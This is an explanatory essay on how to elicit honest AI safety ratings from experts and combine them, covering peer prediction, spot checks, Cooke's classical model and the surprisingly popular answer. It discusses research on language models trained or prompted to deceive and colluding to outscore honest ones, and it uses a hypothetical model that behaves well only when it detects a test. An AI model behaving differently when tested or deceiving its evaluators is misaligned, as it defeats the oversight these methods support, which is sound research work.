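The important assumption is that before looking at the evidence, raters have no reason to expect one item to rank above another. AI companies have reputations, so this is unrealistic unless someone hides the names. Suppose everybody is 90% sure that A is safer than B, and each rater's evidence is right 70% of the time. A rater whose evidence favours B still expects a 62% chance that an honest peer will rank A first, so she earns more by ranking A first, against her own evidence.

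| Method | Report | What raters or the organiser must know | Tasks | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original peer prediction | Any fixed set of answers | Shared starting probabilities, known to the organiser | 1 | 3 or more |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Yes or no | Evidence is positively correlated | 3 or more | 2 or more |
| Correlated agreement | Any fixed set of answers | Organiser knows which answers go together | 2 or 3, or many to estimate this | 2 or more |
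| Bayesian truth serum | Answer and forecast | Shared starting probabilities, which the organiser needn't know | 1 | Very many |
| Robust truth serum | Yes or no, and forecast | As above | 1 | 3 or more |
| Enforced agreement | Yes or no | Evidence is positively correlated | Several | 2 or more |
| Ordinal agreement | Ranking | No item favoured in advance, and evidence more often right than wrong | 2 or more items | 2 or more |

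### Do people answer honestly?

Experiments with people have had mixed results. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the truth serum in a 2012 survey of researchers about questionable research practices. Gao and colleagues count it among three studies in which participants reported truthfully. But nobody could check what the respondents had done, so the survey is less direct evidence than an experiment in which the organisers know what each participant saw.

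In a 2014 online experiment by Gao and colleagues, participants colluded on uninformative answers. Another study from that year found no such collusion, but Shnayder and colleagues point out that participants in that study had many possible answers to choose from, which makes it harder to settle on the same one without talking. Safety ratings usually offer only a few options, and "safe" is an obvious one to settle on.

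### Checking some answers instead

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argue that even the improved methods fail if raters can coordinate on something easy to observe. Students grading essays could base their grades on length or grammar, and AI evaluators could base their ratings on the developer's reputation. If two evaluators therefore rate the same half of the systems "good", Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule gives each an average of 0.5 points, compared with 0.105 for honest work. The rule detects raters who always give the same answer, but not raters who vary their answers together for an irrelevant reason. Gao and colleagues proved that no method can rule this out in every setting if it uses only the raters' reports and the organiser doesn't know how the raters' evidence is related.

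One alternative is to check some reports against a trusted evaluator and pay a flat fee for the rest. If the checks are frequent enough, honesty is each rater's best choice whatever the others do.

In the running example, suppose the organiser uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule but replaces the peer with a trusted evaluator who is always right. An honest rater then averages 0.21 points per checked report, and one who ignores the evidence averages zero. If the work costs her $2,000 per report and a point is worth $50,000, the organiser has to check about 19% of her reports to make honest work worthwhile. If she also gains $10,000 every time she reports "good", she has more reason to always say "good", and the organiser has to check just over half.

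The organiser could instead combine spot checks with peer prediction, scoring raters against their peers' reports whenever there is no trusted report. Gao and colleagues proved that, for all the broadly applicable peer-prediction methods they knew of, this needs at least as many checks as spot checking alone. Spot checking only has to give each rater enough reason to do the work, but peer prediction also has to make honesty more attractive than the best collusion available to the group.

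The proof assumes that raters have no outside stake and that the organiser doesn't mind how much it gives out in total, as when the rewards are marks or badges. Two of the three researchers had also developed a spot-checking system for student grading, and they report that it worked well over three years in a large class. They cite a different scheme that arranges students in a tree. Teachers check the students at the top, and each lower layer is compared with the one above. Government institutes could similarly check a few evaluators, whose reports would then be the standard for others.

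Spot checks, like the repeat checks in Gujarat, are suited to claims that a second team can retest, but not to judgements about the overall risk of catastrophe.

### Peer prediction with language models

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use peer prediction to evaluate and train AI models. Several models answer a question, and a separate judge model estimates how likely one model was to give its answer, before and after reading another model's answer. The other model's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the second estimate to the first. If reading its answer raises the probability from 1% to 4%, its score is ln 4, or about 1.39. The method repeats this for every pair of models, and the judge never has to decide which answer is true.

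In the training experiment, the researchers first trained a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to give deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using answers written by four copies of Llama, one of which had been instructed to deceive. The second round of training undid most of the loss in accuracy, even though the judge had only 135 million parameters. It worked better than training on ordinary grades from a judge with 7 billion parameters.

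The test set contained about 37,000 questions on mathematics, science, law and other subjects. All had known answers, which the researchers used only to check the results.

The researchers also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest models from copies told to deceive. An ordinary AI judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction worked with models more than 100 times the judge's size, and generally worked better as the size gap grew. Their explanation is that a strong judge can work out the likely answer itself, so another model's answer adds little. A weak judge depends on that answer, so an honest answer helps it a lot and a deceptive answer misleads it badly.

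The pattern has exceptions. The honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pairing of judge and models, and one of the best results came from a judge larger than the models it judged. In another test, the correlation between a model's peer-prediction score and whether its answer was correct was 0.19 with a judge of half a billion parameters, but −0.16 with one of 7 billion. An ordinary judge of the larger size reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues note that such correlations are low partly because each answer is either right or wrong. But the larger judge still made peer prediction worse on this measure, so an organiser would have to test judges on questions with known answers before choosing one.

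The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Judging whether an AI system is safe may be more like the humanities than mathematics, at least when evaluators must decide how to weigh different kinds of evidence.

Collusion is also a problem. In a group of four models with a 7-billion-parameter judge, deceptive models outscored honest ones when they made up at least half the group. With a 360-million-parameter judge, honest models still scored higher when half the group was deceptive, but results were mixed when three of the four were. Qiu and colleagues say that protection against collusion needs more research.

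Most of the deceptive models lied because a prompt told them to, but the method also worked on a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. A group of strong models that had all learned the same lie would be a harder test, especially if the same developer had trained them.

### Few systems, few raters and large stakes

Only a few companies build the strongest AI models, so there are few systems to compare. With nine separate scores under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, an honest rater in the running example has about a 40% chance of totaling zero or less, and zero is what a rater who ignores the evidence earns on average. The honest rater would need about 170 scores to be almost sure of a positive total. Raters who care only about their average pay would still be honest, but a careful evaluator who earned less than a careless one might not take part again.

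A panel of seven experts is also far too small for the original truth serum, and its members may know one another well enough to guess what the others will say. Evaluation firms that work for the same developers could coordinate even more easily, and they would earn money by all being lenient, even without an explicit agreement. They can have much more than $10,000 at stake, since an evaluator who reports a danger may lose a contract or its access to the company.

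Peer prediction also works badly for a rater who knows something nobody else could have discovered. An employee may have read internal logs showing that a model behaves well only when it detects a test. Her peers see only test results, so they will see a good sign 80% of the time even though the model is dangerous. Under the original method, she expects a payment of −0.51 for saying "good" and −0.69 for saying "bad". The payment therefore encourages her to hide the danger, even if she has no stake in the rating and all her peers are honest.

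Peer prediction is better suited to large batches of small judgements, such as whether each of 10,000 chatbot answers is harmful. Annotators usually have little at stake, and there are enough judgements to compare. But experts can check a sample of these judgements, so the organiser can usually use spot checks instead. Peer prediction is more useful when AI models make far more judgements than people could check and even experts struggle to tell which are right. An organiser training these models can set their reward directly, so no salary or contract gives them a competing incentive. However, models with the same training may make the same mistakes.

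## How should ratings from unequally informed raters be combined?

Even if every rater on a panel answers honestly, someone still has to combine the answers into one rating. Most panels, including the AI Safety Index's, take an average. A plain average treats all raters as equally well informed, and it works best when their errors are independent.

### What is another rater worth?

Suppose each rater's error has a variance of 1, and 30% of that variance comes from something all the raters share, such as one misleading test report. Any two raters' errors then have a correlation of 0.3, and the average of *n* ratings has an error variance of

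0.3 + 0.7/*n*

With seven raters this is 0.4, the same as for 2.5 independent raters (1/0.4 = 2.5). An eighth rater of the same kind adds the equivalent of 0.08 independent raters, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to no more than 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed more generally that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. The Spearman–Brown formula therefore overestimates the reliability of a panel like this.

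An eighth rater whose errors are unrelated to the others' adds the equivalent of one independent rater, about 12 times as much as another rater like the first seven would add. Her rating should get about 29% of the weight rather than an eighth. An organiser who can add one more rater should therefore look for someone with different evidence.

These figures leave out any bias that raises all the ratings equally, which averaging doesn't reduce.

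### Five rules on one set of ratings

An invented AI system has a true safety score of 40 out of 100, because it behaves well only when it detects a test. Five of its seven raters know only the test results. An embedded evaluator has also read the internal logs that reveal the problem. A manager at the developer believes the system deserves a 74 but rates it 100 to raise the combined rating.

| Rater | Rating | Self-declared expertise (1–5) | Access (1–5) |
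|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 66 | 3 | 1 |
| Another professor | 70 | 4 | 1 |
| Contracted evaluator | 72 | 3 | 2 |
| Government tester | 68 | 2 | 2 |
| Campaigner | 64 | 3 | 1 |
| Developer's manager | 100 | 5 | 4 |
| Embedded evaluator | 40 | 3 | 5 |

The next table compares five ways of combining the ratings. The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest ratings. The last column compares each result with what it would have been if the embedded evaluator hadn't read the logs and had given a rating of 68.

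| Rule | Result | Effect of the manager's exaggeration | Effect of the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 68.6 | +3.7 | −4.0 |
| Median | 68 | 0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 68 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Weights by expertise | 71.4 | +5.7 | −3.7 |
| Weights by access | 67.5 | +6.5 | −8.8 |

The median and the trimmed mean stop the manager from influencing the result, but they also ignore nearly everything the embedded evaluator found, because both raters' scores look like outliers. Weighting by self-declared expertise gives the worst result, because the manager claims the most expertise. Weighting by access gives the most influence to both the logs and the exaggeration, because insiders tend to have both the best evidence and the largest stakes. Excluding the manager for his conflict of interest and weighting the remaining raters by access gives 57, the best result so far but still 17 points too high.

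The embedded evaluator has seen the test results as well as the logs, so the organiser should rely almost entirely on her rating. The five others mostly repeat evidence that she has already taken into account. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses how a decision maker should combine opinions from experts who share evidence like this. But the organiser has to know who has seen what, because the seven numbers would be the same if a rival with a grudge had given the 40.

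If the embedded evaluator can show the logs to the others, they can rate again, as in Delphi or IDEA, which would work better than any of the five rules. Weights matter more when the evidence has to stay confidential.

Choosing the wrong weights can increase error more than choosing the best weights reduces it. Suppose one rater's typical error is 5 points and another's is 15, and their errors are independent. A plain average has a typical error of 7.9. The best weights, 90% and 10%, reduce it to 4.7, but giving 90% to the less accurate rater increases it to 13.5. This is one reason economic forecasters often find that a simple average does just as well, despite decades of trying to estimate the best weights. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013) studies when unequal weights are worthwhile, given that groups seldom recognise expertise fully.

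For rare risks, the type of average can matter more than the weights. If three raters put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, the ordinary mean is about 1 in 30, while the geometric mean and the median are 1 in 1,000. The ordinary mean is right if each rater is equally likely to know the true risk, but it depends almost entirely on the highest estimate. If the most optimistic rater said 1 in a billion instead, the geometric mean would fall to about 1 in 22,000, while the ordinary mean would hardly change. An organiser who expects raters to understate a risk should therefore avoid the geometric mean.

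### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, devised what he calls the classical model, which weights experts by their measured performance instead of their claimed expertise. Governments and international bodies have used it on questions such as volcanic eruptions, melting ice sheets and food poisoning.

1. Each expert answers the real questions and about ten test questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the test questions, but the organiser does or soon will.
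2. For each question, the expert gives a best guess and a range. The truth should have a 5% chance of being below the range, a 5% chance of being above it, and an even chance of being on either side of the best guess.
3. The organiser calculates a calibration score, which Cooke prefers to call statistical accuracy. If the expert's stated chances were right, how likely would a record at least this far from them be?
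4. The organiser also calculates an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Doubling it corresponds roughly to halving the width of the ranges.
5. The weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight.

The three invented experts below each answered ten test questions. Ideally, an expert's ranges would contain about nine of the ten true values, and the true values would fall above the expert's best guesses about as often as below them.

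| Expert | True values below the range, in its lower part, in its upper part, above it | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 42% |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.005 | 0 |
| C | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.47 | 58% |

Six of Expert B's ten ranges missed the true value, even though B sounds the most precise. Expert C is less accurate than A but gets more weight because C's ranges are much narrower.

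The organiser then combines the experts' whole probability distributions, not just their best guesses or the ends of their ranges. If one expert is nearly sure that a number is between 0 and 1 and another that it is between 10 and 11, averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which both consider almost impossible. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) report in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* that 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, and the average of the experts' best guesses was 533. Averaging their distributions, even with equal weights, gave a best guess close to 200.

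In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) argues that experts' best guesses can include errors so extreme that adding experts makes the average worse. He finds that adding experts does help if each provides a probability distribution.

### Does the classical model beat equal weights?

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. The experts differed enormously in accuracy, and the paper reports that fewer than a third were statistically accurate. Reputation doesn't seem to help identify the good ones. Cooke writes in *Resources* magazine that good expert forecasting does not correlate with citations or status.

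Colson and Cooke found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when judged on the same questions used to set the weights. This comparison favors performance weights, because they were set using the answers to those questions. The questions the experts were consulted about would make a fairer test, but their answers seldom become known. Researchers therefore use cross-validation, which sets the weights with some of the questions whose answers are known and judges them on the rest.

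Robert Clemen raised this problem in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008) and also asked whether the model rewards experts for answering every question honestly. He left out one test question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng then used the same method and found a significant advantage for performance weights on 28 studies, but no significant advantage on 40.

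Cooke objects that leaving out one question at a time is biased against his model. In his example, one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the organiser removes one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. The organiser then judges this forecast on the tail he removed. Repeated for all ten tosses, this procedure makes the weighted forecast look about 90 times worse than the equal-weight forecast.

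Although the bias is real, the lopsided weights deserve part of the penalty. If the organiser tested them on ten new tosses, again half heads, the forecast would look twice as bad as it would with equal weights. The two experts are equally good, so the lopsided weights reflect luck, and a fair test should penalise them.

To reduce the bias, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the test questions and judged them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. On average, the combined score of performance weights was 1.44 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.36 times on the questions used to set the weights. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. They also shuffled the answers among the members of each panel and found that luck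 couldn't explain the differences between experts.

But a win here means a higher product of accuracy and information, the same measure that sets the weights. On accuracy alone, equal weights scored 0.54 on average and performance weights 0.43. Cooke and colleagues consider this a small loss in exchange for narrower ranges, since a perfectly accurate expert would average 0.5. Someone deciding whether a system could cause a catastrophe might prefer a wider range that is more likely to contain the truth.

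Much of the benefit doesn't require performance weights. The average of the experts' best guesses had a typical error 1.65 times that of the best guess from the performance-weighted distributions, and 1.46 times that of the best guess from the equally weighted ones. Asking experts for ranges and combining them with equal weights therefore brought about three quarters of the improvement (on a logarithmic scale), and the performance weights brought the rest. This comparison may overstate the weights' share, because it seems to have used the same questions that set the weights.

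Cooke invented the classical model and co-wrote its most favourable evaluations, though the data are public. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *There is Data, and then there is Data*, insist that only experiments can show whether unequal weights are useful. They had earlier criticised the model, and *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) replied that their evaluation had not used extensive public data on experts' performance. The data favour the model, but a randomised experiment on AI experts would be more convincing.

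### What could AI safety raters be tested on?

A test question should resemble the real question and have an answer within months. For example, an evaluator could ask raters how many hours outsiders will need to break a new model's safeguards, or how often the model will misuse its tools in a test that someone has run but not published. It could also show them everything known about an older model before its release and ask which problems emerged later. Employees may already know the answers to such questions, which would make them look like better raters than they are.

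Test questions also measure skill more than honesty. A manager could answer all ten as well as he can, earn a large weight, and then exaggerate on the only question that affects a release. The classical model wouldn't detect this, and the weight it gave him would increase the damage.

There is some evidence of how AI experts do when the truth arrives. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. Four of them concern AI progress:

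| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The best score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The best score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| The best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

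Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. Raters who underestimate what models can do will tend to overrate the models' safety, at least when judging whether a model has a dangerous ability. Because most forecasters erred in the same direction, averaging could remove only part of the error. But across all questions with known answers, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation.

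An organiser who set weights from these four questions, treating them as independent, would multiply the probabilities and favour the experts' view over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, probably explains much of all four results. Counting them as one question reduces the odds to less than 3 to 1. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so the choice of test questions could largely decide which group gets more weight.

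Short-term accuracy may also be a poor guide to who is right about catastrophic risk. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Test questions could still be used to identify which raters give honest ranges and which keep up with the field, but not yet whose estimate of catastrophic risk to believe.

A newer survey suggests that the underestimation continued. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025, the median expert on the institute's AI panel expected the best model in 2026 to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure within months of the survey closing, although a reader pointed out below the article that this was only five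 problems out of 15, so the exact percentage means little. The median also hid a lot of disagreement, as a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

### The surprisingly popular answer

A minority may know something that the majority doesn't, and test questions won't help if nobody has time to write them. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask each person for an answer and a forecast of how others will answer, as the Bayesian truth serum does. They then choose the answer that is more common than people predicted, even if most people reject it.

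The standard example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be in the minority. The correct answer, "no", therefore gets more votes than people predicted.

The same method could work for an AI system. Suppose 100 raters assess a system that is in fact dangerous, but all of them initially think there is a 75% chance that it is safe. They know that about 95% of them would call it safe if it were safe, and 70% if it were dangerous, because only some of them would come across the evidence of danger.

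| Vote | Raters | Confidence in own vote | Predicted share of "safe" votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 70 | 80% | 90% |
| Unsafe | 30 | 67% | 78% |

On average, raters predict that 86% will say "safe", but only 70% do. "Unsafe" is surprisingly popular, with 30% of the votes instead of the predicted 14%. Giving more weight to confident raters would make the result worse here, because the raters who are wrong are more confident.

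The method works because the raters don't know whether the system is safe, so their predictions fall between 70% and 95%. In a large group, the actual share must be close to one of those two figures. If it is below the average prediction, the system is probably dangerous.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions where they also asked about confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than votes weighted by confidence. The improvement was much larger for state capitals (48%) than for general knowledge (14%), where most people predicted a fairly even split.

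The art experiment is the most similar to safety ratings. Art professionals know that most works are cheap, so they hesitate to call any particular one expensive. For a work worth $100,000, a typical professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each vote reflected the same general knowledge about prices, so the panel in effect counted that knowledge many times. The surprisingly popular method needed only about 25% of the votes to call a work expensive. Safety raters who all know that most models cause no catastrophe could similarly underestimate the risk from a model that might cause one.

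The method can still fail when the evidence is misleading. If nobody has read the only logs that could reveal a problem, there is no informed minority. On a small panel, a slight difference in the predictions can also reverse the result. With seven raters, one vote for "unsafe" is 14% of the total, so "unsafe" wins if the panel predicted 13% and loses if it predicted 15%.

Conflicts of interest are a more serious problem, because a minority that votes "unsafe" for selfish reasons can look like an informed one. Suppose the system in the example is safe, but 20 of the 100 raters work for rivals and always vote "unsafe". If the other 80 vote as expected, "unsafe" gets 24% of the votes. The other raters predicted only about 10%, so the method wrongly rates the system unsafe. Raters can also manipulate the result by predicting few votes for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest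 rewarding honest answers with the Bayesian truth serum, but the rewards would have to outweigh the raters' stakes in the outcome.

### Estimating each rater's severity and accuracy

Organisers who have many ratings from the same people can estimate how reliable each person is without knowing any true answers. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known method for categorical ratings, such as yes or no. It starts with the majority's answer for each item. It then estimates how often each rater disagrees with those answers, recalculates the answers with more weight on the reliable raters, and repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

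Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe. The model estimates that one rater catches 90% of the unsafe answers and two others catch 30% each, while each of the three wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. If the first rater flags an answer and the other two pass it, there is a 52% chance that it is unsafe, so the better rater's flag outweighs the two passes even though most answers are safe.

For grades, researchers often use a many-facet Rasch model. It assumes that the chance of a high grade depends on how good the system is, how severe the rater is, and how demanding the criterion is, and it estimates all three together. This can correct the grades of companies that happened to be assigned a harsh rater.

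Both methods require raters to rate some of the same companies. Suppose one rater gives companies A and B 60 and 50, and another gives C and D 80 and 70. The second rater may be more lenient, or C and D may be safer. If the second rater also gives B a 65, she seems to be 15 points more lenient, so the first would have given C and D 65 and 55. One shared company gives only a rough estimate. If each rating has a typical random error of 4 points, the estimated difference in leniency has a typical error of 5.7 points with one shared company and 1.9 with nine.

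The Future of Life Institute could use such a model on its AI Safety Index if enough reviewers grade several domains or take part in several editions. It could then check whether the low grades for existential safety are due to harsh reviewers.

However, these models estimate each rater's reliability from how often the raters agree with each other. If six raters pass 100 systems on the basis of flattering test reports, and the only rater who has read the logs flags ten of the systems, the Dawid–Skene method will start from the majority rating that all 100 are safe. It will then count her ten flags as false alarms and give her ratings less weight. A Rasch model similarly can't detect that every rater is 10 points too lenient, because it measures each rater's severity relative to the others.

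Some methods can find a few experts in a larger crowd. *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing* (2019) describes one that combines several questions into a single "hyper question" and takes a majority vote on the combined answers. Two people who guess at random among five options have a 1 in 125 chance of matching on three questions, while experts who know the answers match every time. But people who have all read the same misleading report also match every time, so the method may select them instead of the experts. To prevent this, the organiser has to include some systems whose true level of safety it has independently established.

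### Reporting the disagreement

An organiser can also publish the individual ratings, or at least their spread, next to the combined one. In the invented example, readers given only the median of 68 would not know that ratings ranged from 40 to 100, that the lowest came from the only person who had read the internal logs, or that the highest came from a manager at the developer. For each rating, the organiser could state what the rater had seen, who paid them, and what evidence would change their mind.

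Dissent is especially valuable when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose seven raters each independently have a 30% chance of noticing a serious flaw and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. The organiser has to decide how many alarms should trigger an investigation.

| Alarms needed | Flawed systems investigated | Safe systems investigated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 92% | 30% |
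| 2 of 7 | 67% | 4% |
| 4 of 7 (a majority) | 13% | Under 0.1% |

A majority vote would miss most of the flaws. Investigating after a single alarm would catch nearly all of them, but would also mean investigating almost a third of the safe systems. That many false alarms can be acceptable when an alarm only leads to an investigation, but hardly when it leads to an automatic ban. The single-alarm rule also lets a rival on the panel trigger an investigation at will. The organiser can limit this by requiring dissenters to name specific evidence that others can check.

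Publishing everything also has drawbacks. Readers with no time to study seven opinions will pick the one they like, and a developer will quote the highest. On a small panel, a list of what each rater saw can reveal who the raters are, so the organiser may have to describe access and stakes in broad categories, such as "has read internal logs" or "owns shares in the developer".

A combined number is still useful for comparing many systems, and a regulator may need one to apply a rule consistently. The regulator can choose the formula before seeing any ratings, so that nobody can pick one to get a convenient answer. It can also publish the dissent alongside the combined number. For a single decision about a dangerous ability, the best-informed dissenter's reasons are usually more useful than a more precise average.
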